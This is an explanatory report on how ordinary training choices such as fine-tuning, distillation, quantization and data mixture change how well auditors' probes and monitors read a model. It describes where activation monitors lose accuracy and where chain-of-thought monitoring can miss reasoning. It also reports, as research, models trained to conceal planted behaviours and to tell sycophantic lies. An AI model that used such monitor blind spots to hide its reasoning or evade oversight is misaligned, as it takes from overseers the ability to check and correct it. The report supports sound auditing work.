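# How ordinary training choices change how auditable a model is

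## What auditors read in a model, and which training choices can change it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Developers choose the training text, the procedure and the objective, but not what the network stores or how it arrives at an answer, and nobody can yet explain most of what a large model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it.

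An audit tries to establish particular facts despite that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly, for outside checks on everything from a company's models to its governance records. When the model itself is audited, an examiner uses a tool and some degree of access to answer a question. Auditability is how reliably an examiner with stated access and tools can find out a stated fact about what a model represents, computes or will do.

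### Auditable with respect to what

A model is auditable only with respect to a particular question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, consider three questions: how much a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people, whether a developer reported the model's real response to a query or substituted another, and whether a chatbot's reply is a lie. An auditor can estimate the difference between groups by counting outputs. But a reply may contain no sign that it is a lie, so the same model can be easy to audit for fairness and hard to audit for honesty.

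Auditors have different degrees of access to a model. Goyal and colleagues order these from the reply text, to the probabilities the model gave each word, to the internal layers, starting with those nearest the output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they typically hold. A model's owner has white-box access, which includes the weights, the training data and the pipeline. A firm that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which includes logs, system prompts and records of the model's actions. An outside regulator usually has black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. The two schemes differ in their middle levels (word probabilities in one, server logs in the other), so "grey-box" needs to be defined wherever it appears.

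The tool matters because information can be present but useless to a given reader. An encrypted letter contains its whole message, but someone with no key and little computing time learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of information that depends on the computation available to the reader, so decryption creates usable information. Another method might do better with the same access, so Goyal and colleagues treat the best score their tools reach as a lower bound on what that access permits.

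Auditability is different from capability, since a model may multiply long numbers without error while nobody can trace how. It is also different from alignment, which is whether a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. If a tool detects a model's harmful aim every time, that model is badly aligned but highly auditable on that one question. Auditability is more easily confused with a model's willingness to explain itself. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviours. They gave the models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to disclose the behaviour when asked. Asking such a model directly rarely works, but an auditor can still force the opening words of its reply or inspect its internals. Even when a model's answer sounds frank, the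 auditor still has to check it.

### Four things to read

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to the list. In simplified form, after layer $\ell$ the list is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $a_k$ is what layer $k$'s attention heads add (they carry information between tokens) and $m_k$ is what its remaining part, the multi-layer perceptron, adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

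A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) builds a probe that detects harmful requests. He records the activation $x$ that each of a few hundred labelled prompts produces at one layer, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is high for harmful prompts and low for safe ones. The prompts come from XSTest, a test set that uses alarming words in both safe and harmful prompts, such as a safe question about killing a Python process and a harmful one about killing a person. A probe trained on data without this overlap may be little more than a keyword detector. The score depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$, so an activation can change greatly in directions perpendicular to $w$ without changing the score.

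The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–safe pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a live monitor can keep its AUC after an update and still raise far too many alarms. This matters in practice because probing, which began as a diagnostic for researchers, is now used for more than research, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes its adaptation into active safety monitoring.

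A probe needs a question in advance. To find properties that nobody has named beforehand, researchers look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that respond to one recognisable property, such as text in French or a mention of a dog. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition: a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Let a single number carry two yes-or-no features,

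$$h = f_{\text{French}} - f_{\text{dog}}.$$

When $h$ is 1, the text is French, and when $h$ is −1, it is about a dog. A French text about a dog gives 0, the same as a text with neither feature. If both features are rare, they almost never occur together, and a reader that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly. A linear reader, which can only rescale $h$ and add a constant, never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature.

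A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network for undoing this packing. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* runs 50 generic prompts through the suspect model and collects the 50 strongest features at each token. If a feature for flattery kept turning up on neutral questions, the auditor would have a lead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges an assumption behind much of the work with sparse dictionaries, that plain neurons are uninterpretable.

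Probes and features concern the information a model holds, while a circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a task. The textbook example is the induction head, in which two attention heads together continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" comes up again, one head has already marked "Lovelace" with the token that preceded it, and the other finds that mark and raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next word. Researchers test a proposed circuit by checking whether its components alone reproduce the model's performance on a set of examples. Barez and colleagues warn that such an explanation may be correct but incomplete, because other pathways can contribute to the same behaviour.

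The last thing auditors can read is ordinary language. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought (CoT). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why it may be informative. Within a transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, information moves only upward through the layers, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. Long serial reasoning therefore needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks a model may reason in writing merely out of habit, which is a weaker basis for oversight. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown. The prediction is easy in one of the paper's examples, where an agent writes, in effect, that it is transferring money because a website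 instructed it to.

### The training choices

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text in that body, such as web pages, code, books and different languages. Developers adjust it to improve general ability and to keep out material they do not want the model to repeat. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering out toxic text to reduce harmful output as common practice.

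Regularization is any pressure during training towards simpler or smaller solutions. The most common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the training data offset the shrinkage. Developers use it in pretraining and often afterwards, to stabilise training and to stop the model from fitting accidental patterns in its data.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into a product. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on example responses, for instance to make it follow instructions or adopt a house style. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small low-rank addition to them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers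 use it to fit models to human preferences and, increasingly, to train them on mathematics and code, where a program can verify the result. If training rewards only the final answer, it puts no direct pressure on the CoT. Under process supervision, developers also reward the reasoning, for example for being short or inoffensive.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger model. The aim is to get much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the running cost, and Tsatsos calls it the usual way to make small reasoning models. DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 800,000 curated samples, with no reinforcement learning stage, so distillation and fine-tuning are sometimes the same operation.

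Model merging averages or sums the weights of several fine-tuned models to produce one model without retraining. This saves the expense of training one model on everything at once. Engineers also use "merging" to mean folding a single LoRA addition into its own base model before serving it, which is a much smaller step.

Compression generally comes last, shortly before deployment. Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some weights to zero to save memory or computation. Developers accept either if the compressed model does about as well as the original on their benchmarks.

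Developers judge each of these choices by loss, cost or behaviour, and nobody checks what it does to an auditor's tools. This is all we mean by "unintentional", which excludes deliberate interventions in either direction, such as the training against disclosure in *AuditBench*, or the extra loss term that Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, uses to keep chosen content readable to a linear classifier. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes the ordinary situation, in which operators quantize, fine-tune and merge a deployed model without updating the probe that monitors it, and finds that fine-tuning often leaves the probe out of date. Similarly, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the method used to plant a behaviour changes how well interpretability tools find it. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* observes that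 interpretability work typically treats trained models as fixed objects, and argues that training should be part of the interpretability pipeline.

We can expect side effects because a model's activations can change without changing its outputs or loss. Suppose a layer reads an activation $x$ through a matrix $M$. If the activation is rotated to $Rx$ and the matrix becomes $MR^{-1}$, the product is still $Mx$, but a probe fitted to the old $x$ now points in the wrong direction. Similarly, Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that the residual streams of separate models can use different coordinate systems even when they have the same width.

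### Moved, entangled or lost

Suppose a probe for harmful requests is fitted to one version of a model. After the developer updates the model, the AUC of the frozen probe (the old probe, applied unchanged) falls from 0.95 to 0.6. The auditor cannot tell from the AUC alone why it fell.

The information the probe uses may have moved to a different direction in the new version. Suppose harmful and safe prompts differed along a single direction in the old version, and the update rotated this direction by an angle $\theta$ toward one along which prompts had barely varied. The frozen probe then keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups, which is 0.87 at 30 degrees and zero at 90. A probe refit on the new activations works as well as the old one did. This is representational drift, and the auditor has to update the probe to correct for it. That may not require new labels,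 since Duan and Dingeto both describe a repair that runs the same prompts through both versions and fits a map from the new activations to the old.

Or the direction for harm may have become entangled with another, perhaps the one for alarming vocabulary. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

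where each $v$ is a direction of length one. At an overlap of 0.8, a reader pointed straight along the harm direction picks up 80% of the strength of any alarming but innocent wording. A refit probe can turn away from the vocabulary direction until that interference vanishes, but it then registers harm at only 0.6 of full strength, and noise counts for more. When a layer holds more features than dimensions, no linear reader can cancel every overlap at once. Refitting helps here without restoring the old accuracy. A nonlinear reader might do better, as with the French text and the dog, which is why Shi and colleagues caution that a low linear-probe score need not mean a feature is absent.

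If the information is lost, harmful and safe prompts produce the same distribution of activations at that layer, and no reader can score above 0.5. Dingeto calls this representation collapse and Duan calls it signal erasure. It is the hardest of these diagnoses to establish, because nobody can try every reader and another layer may still hold the information. Behaviour offers a partial check, because if the updated model still refuses harmful requests and answers the innocent lookalikes, some part of it must still distinguish the two.

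The same diagnoses apply, though less neatly, to the other things auditors read. An old SAE may fail where a retrained one finds the same features again, and a task may move from one attention head to another. In written reasoning, a model could drift into shorthand that a monitor can learn, or into phrasing that appears in both honest and dishonest work. It could also do the relevant reasoning in its activations without writing any of it down. An auditor who has only the text would then miss that information, but one with access to the activations may still find it.

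## Whether a probe still works after the model is updated

Fitting a new probe takes labelled prompts and engineering time, so an operator who changes a model has good reason to keep the old probe if it still works. Duan tested whether old probes still work on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four monitors. The first separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second detects personal data in a text. The third distinguishes high-stakes from low-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts built from matched templates. The fourth is called "refusal-compliance", but its XSTest labels record whether a request is safe, not whether the model refuses it.

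For each monitor, Duan trained linear probes on the original model at six layers, five times per layer on different subsamples of the training data. The probes use the activation at the last token of the prompt in the model's chat format, which wraps the user's text in markers for the start and end of each turn. Duan then updated the original model in twelve separate ways and applied every probe unchanged to each updated model. Five of the updates were forms of quantization. Three added a LoRA adapter trained on general instructions, on refusals, or on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

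Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five subsamples make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the quantization methods had public checkpoints only for Qwen, so 2,520 cells remained. Before the full run, Duan decided to count a loss of 0.05 AUC as a big drop and a probe that ended below 0.70 AUC as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Cells ending below 0.70 |
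|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant-style) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA folded into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 16 had a big drop, compared with 752 of the 1,680 fine-tuning cells. If the cutoff for a big drop is set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cells that had one stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve the function a model computes, which also mostly preserves its activations, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

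The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four per model, and cells that share an adapter tend to fail together. Duan retrained the refusal adapter with different random seeds and found that the median change varied by at most 0.024. So a single unusual training run does not explain the result, but the evidence still covers only two models.

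The choice of monitor mattered about as much as the choice of update. Privacy probes had a big drop in 57% of their cells, harmfulness probes in 36%, high-stakes probes in 21% and XSTest probes in 8%. These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the quantization cells, which had only 16 big drops in total. Even if all 16 were in privacy probes, 344 of the 420 privacy probes tested after fine-tuning (82%) had a big drop, compared with at most 50 of 420 XSTest probes (12%).

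To explain the privacy result, Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or an address is a narrow detail, which a model may store along directions where activations vary little and which fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters also changed how the model handles personal data, which the probe was meant to detect. But training on the behavior a probe is meant to detect doesn't always destabilize the probe, since training on refusals left the XSTest probes fairly stable.

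AUC also understates how much worse the probes get. A live monitor has to keep false alarms rare, so its operator cares about recall, the share of true cases it catches, at a strict threshold. For the harmfulness probes, median AUC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probes, median AUC fell by 0.014 and median recall by 12 points. The recall figures are noisy because the test sets held at most about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate amounts to one or two prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, recall still fell by 9 points for the harmfulness probes and 7 points for the high-stakes probes.

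### Refitting usually restores the accuracy

A frozen probe's failure leaves open whether the information moved or disappeared. Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells and measured what share of the lost AUC came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{refit}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{frozen}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{frozen}}}.$$

The median was 0.981, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would typically return to about 0.948. In these cells, fine-tuning mostly moved the information but left it readable, and a repair that needs no new labels also worked. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took its training signal from the probes themselves, which no routine update does, and a freshly trained probe still did about as well afterwards as one trained on the original model.

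Refitting a probe does not always restore its accuracy this fully. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model as it underwent reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts list several names, each with a task, then insert distracting words and ask for the task of one name. The probe predicts the right task from the activation at the end of the question. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over training. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss.

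The model's own accuracy on the task also fell, from 0.590 to 0.510 with ten names in the prompt, so the link between name and task may have weakened inside the model as well as moved. The result comes from a single training run, and another measurement with refitted probes on the same run showed no clear trend. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume full recovery, but one run is too little evidence to estimate how often recovery falls short.

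Refitting also requires labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for. Lies told under pressure are hard to collect, so an auditor might train the probe on plain true and false statements and hope that it generalises. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to agree with the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A refit probe could therefore score well on test data similar to its training data and still miss the lies that matter more.

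### The direction can rotate while the AUC stays put

Tsatsos tested much heavier updates and found almost no loss in probe performance. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it and the developer's own chat model. He divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing one type of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training.

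The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. Their AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. A small loss is still possible, because there are only eight test groups and the training sets overlap. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval for distillation extends down to −0.045. But the result held on a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

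The activations had still changed. Tsatsos defines a model's safety direction as the line from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30 to 35 degrees, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17 to 34. Distillation also rotated directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. The angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUC.

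How much should a 30-degree rotation cost? Suppose that the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two averages are $d$ apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

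where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For two classes two standard deviations apart, this gives $\Phi(1.41) = 0.92$. Now rotate the line between the averages by 30 degrees and keep its length the same. The frozen probe keeps a share $\cos 30^\circ = 0.87$ of the separation, which leaves the averages 1.73 apart along the old direction, and its AUC is $\Phi(1.22) = 0.89$. The loss is small because AUC is a compressed scale near the top. It grows quickly at larger angles: the same probe would score 0.84 at 45 degrees and 0.76 at 60.

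By this calculation, distillation should have lowered the probes' scores by about 0.03 to 0.045, but the measured losses were smaller. One reason is that the line between the averages turns in the example but doesn't get longer. Fine-tuning can also keep the old difference and add a new one in another direction. If the averages stay 2 apart along the old direction and the update moves them 1.15 apart along a perpendicular one, the line between them again turns by 30 degrees. The gap along the frozen probe's direction is still 2, so the probe still scores 0.92, though a refit probe could use both differences and reach 0.95.

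In all eight successors, a probe trained on the successor scored higher than the original probe had on the base model. With Qwen2.5-14B, the original probe scored 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 on the chat model, while a probe refit on the chat model scored 0.951. The original probe missed some of the separation available in the chat model, but the chat model had more separation than the base model.

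The other reason is that the angle describes the line between the averages, and the probe may use a different direction. The weights of a logistic regression also depend on how activations vary within each class, so part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe ignores. To check this, Tsatsos converted his AUCs back into separations. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refit probe found, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine of the angle. On the chat models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less. He calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four model families.

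For an auditor, measuring the angle between the old and new probe directions is a poor substitute for running the old probe on labelled prompts.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Duan and Tsatsos hardly disagree on XSTest, where Duan's probes lost a median of 0.005 and none became unusable. Most of the poor results in Duan's benchmark come from the privacy and harmfulness monitors, which Tsatsos did not test, so much of the apparent conflict may be due to what each probe was trained to detect.

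XSTest probes can still perform worse after fine-tuning, however. Bakker and Louizos trained them on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The frozen probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger, averaged over the same six layers that Duan used. Some of the difference from Duan's figure may arise because Bakker and Louizos report means, which a few badly damaged probes lower much more than they lower a median. Differences in the fine-tuning recipe could account for the rest. Either way, the property a probe monitors can't fully explain how well it works after fine-tuning.

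A lucky choice of layer doesn't explain Tsatsos's result. He picked a good layer for each model, while the other two studies used a fixed spread of layers, but he also tested a simpler probe, which scores prompts along the safety direction, at every layer of every network. Its worst loss at any layer was 0.030.

The choice of token looks more promising. Tsatsos fed in the prompts without chat formatting and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, so on short prompts his probe mostly used the request itself. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, the position from which the model starts its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the two kinds of position directly. On six base models, he fitted probes that distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts, then applied them to the post-trained versions. He measured the damage as the loss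 of separation, using the same $d$ as above.

The average loss in $d$ was at most 0.15 at every depth on the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, the loss grew with depth, reaching between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For scale, a fall in $d$ from 3 to 2 lowers the AUC from 0.98 to 0.92. Many of the probes on the text tokens were already near-perfect before the update, which would hide a small decline, but the harder set of short chat messages gave similar results.

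Refitting did not fully repair the probes at the last token. In four of the six model families, separation with a refit probe at that token was lower after post-training than before on at least one set of texts, by as much as 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B. An auditor who used only that token would conclude that some of the information was gone, even though it was almost unchanged at the text tokens. This pattern makes sense if post-training mainly changes how a model turns what it has read into an answer, since that happens at the positions after the text. Position also mattered in a smaller check by Duan: across 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

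Some probes that read the last token do keep working after an update. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using the last token at a single layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. On the instruction-tuned version, these probes came within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on that version. By contrast, the refusal direction transferred poorly. Removing the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Probes for properties of the text, such as truth, don't always transfer better than directions for behaviours taught by post-training, such as refusal. Duan's privacy probes detect a property of the text, and they were the most fragile of all.

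How much an update degrades a probe also depends on the model. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on invented documents designed to give them new beliefs and habits. They trained truth probes on the original models and used them to tell real people and things from fictional ones. With the same method, the frozen probes' AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

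Some of the drop in AUC for Qwen may reflect a change in what the model treats as true rather than a failure of the probe. After the fine-tuning, the model assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, up from 1%. A probe for what the model treats as true should then give Harry Potter a higher score, but the test counts this as an error.

No single factor accounts for all these results. The kind of update, the property being probed, the token position and the model each made a large difference in at least one case. Applying Tsatsos's eight-token average to Duan's fine-tuned models would show how much of the gap between their findings is due to token position.

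### Whether the probe detects meaning or wording

A probe that still works after an update may never have been detecting the right thing. If it mainly detects keywords, it may keep scoring well because the updated model still has to represent the words it is given. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which Tsatsos discusses, found that their probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that simple word counts did just as well.

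To check whether a probe detects more than vocabulary, researchers can train a second classifier on the text alone and compare the two on the same prompts. Tsatsos tried text-only classifiers based on single words, pairs of words, short sequences of characters and prompt length. The best one used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat it on every held-out group in all four model families. Since XSTest puts the same alarming words into safe and unsafe prompts, this is good evidence that the activations contained information beyond vocabulary.

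Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, which uses prompts written by a different method. The text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the probes scored 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B the lead was only 0.03, within the uncertainty. The probes were very good at the easier task of telling toxic requests from ordinary instructions, with AUCs of 0.944 or more, so a developer who tested only on that task would conclude that the monitor was excellent.

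The probes' errors show that they were, to a fair extent, detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

A probe that keeps working after an update is less impressive if it relies on surface cues. Laubrock reports that classifiers based on word sequences also separated his human and AI texts well, so his stable probes at the text tokens may have depended partly on such cues. Surface cues don't guarantee stability, though, since the probes that broke most often were those for the presence of a phone number, which is a superficial property.

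The probes' thresholds transferred less reliably than their rankings of prompts. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Updating the model caused a similar problem. When he applied the base models' probes to the distilled models, the probes' AUC on OR-Bench barely fell, and in one case it rose by 0.042. But they flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, up from 29–42%.

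## How the data mixture changes how clearly a concept is represented

An auditor can refit a probe after an update, but this helps little if the model never formed a clear direction for the concept. Whether it did depends partly on the pretraining data. Under superposition, any part of the model that reads one feature also picks up part of another, but these errors raise the training loss only when they occur. If a concept appears in one document in a million, confusing it with something else barely raises the loss. Common concepts should therefore get fairly separate directions, while rare ones should share directions with other concepts.

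*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which proposed much of this theory, found a similar effect in very small networks. Features of equal frequency and importance spread out into regular shapes. As one feature became rarer or less important than the rest, the shape distorted gradually and then changed abruptly into a different one.

Li and colleagues measure this crowding with the entanglement $E_i$, the largest absolute cosine between a feature's direction and any other feature's direction. They take the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. If "friendly" points exactly away from "hostile", a reader for one also works for the other with the sign flipped.

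Geometry sets a floor under this number. For $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, with $N > M$, the Welch bound is

$$\max_i E_i \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}}.$$

Twelve directions of length one in 4 dimensions have 144 dot products, including each direction's product with itself. For $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, the squares of these products must add up to at least $N^2/M$, which is 36 here. Each direction's product with itself is 1, which accounts for 12. The squares of the other 132 products must therefore add up to at least 24, so their mean square is at least 0.18 and the largest product is at least $\sqrt{0.18}$, or 0.43, in absolute value. Reaching that bound would require every pair to overlap equally, which is impossible for 12 directions in 4 dimensions. A largest overlap of 0.5 is possible, using all the directions that have exactly two nonzero coordinates of equal size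 and counting opposite directions once. When the total is at its minimum of 24, one feature can get a clearer direction only if others overlap more.

### Toxic text in a toy model and in Olmo-1B

Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training data came from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. This gave twelve distinct sequences, which served as the features. One generator supplied less data than the other two. The researchers varied its share and trained ten models on each mixture. Entanglement was about 0.8 for the well-represented features. It started higher for the rare features, but fell sharply toward the same level as their data increased. Even the common features were far more entangled than the minimum set by the Welch bound, so the bound is a poor guide to what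 training produces.

The larger experiment used Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean data was C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic data came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

They then compared a model trained on C4 alone with one trained on the 25% mixture. For each of the 384 attention heads, they fitted a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated remarks about demographic groups. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model that had seen 4chan, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.18. That model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. This matters more than the average because an auditor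 can use the best heads and ignore the rest.

The data mixture also affected steering. Inference-time intervention shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. Li and colleagues applied it to the 30 selected heads to steer the model away from toxicity. The table gives the toxicity of the output on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100, with the model's loss on ordinary web text in brackets. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

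| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 28.3 (2.72) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| With 10% 4chan | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 8.2 (2.85) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. But weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and raised its loss much less. This is better evidence than the probe result, because the effect is large and steering works only if the direction has some influence on what the model writes. The 4chan data also helped with other methods, though by very different amounts. With 10% 4chan data, toxicity was 37.6 instead of 39.3 after supervised fine-tuning, and 27.5 instead of 38.9 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

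The evidence that the toy model's result carries over to Olmo is indirect, because Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in Olmo, not entanglement. Probe accuracy can improve for other reasons. The model trained on 25% 4chan data saw more text in total, and the forum posts may have taught it about the demographic groups in ToxiGen as much as about toxicity. The p-value of 0.0002 for the probe gain describes a difference between two networks' heads and gives little information about how much the gain would vary if someone repeated the training. Steering worked best at 10% 4chan and got worse beyond that, but the probe comparison covers only the two ends of the range, so it is unknown whether the mixture that makes toxicity easiest to steer also makes it easiest to detect.

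### How often a fact appears

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at facts instead of toxicity, and counted how often each one occurred in the training data. They took 24 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation they fitted a single linear map,

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

from the activation $s$ at the subject's name ("Miles Davis") to the activation $o$ from which the model produces the answer ("trumpet"). If the map is a good description of what the model does, one can use it to edit $s$ so that the model answers "guitar". The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

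In the OLMo models, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in pretraining. The frequency of the subject or the answer alone predicted the score less well. The score was nearly always over 0.9 when the average number of joint appearances was above a threshold of about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training the relation passed this threshold.

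The relation between stars and their constellations should worry an auditor. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. So the model could use facts that a linear tool captured poorly. This was unusual. Only one other relation had accuracy far above its causality score, and accuracy and causality differed by 11 points on average in the final model. For most facts, the exposure that lets the model answer also makes the fact's representation linear. The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues counted frequencies in existing corpora and did not change them.

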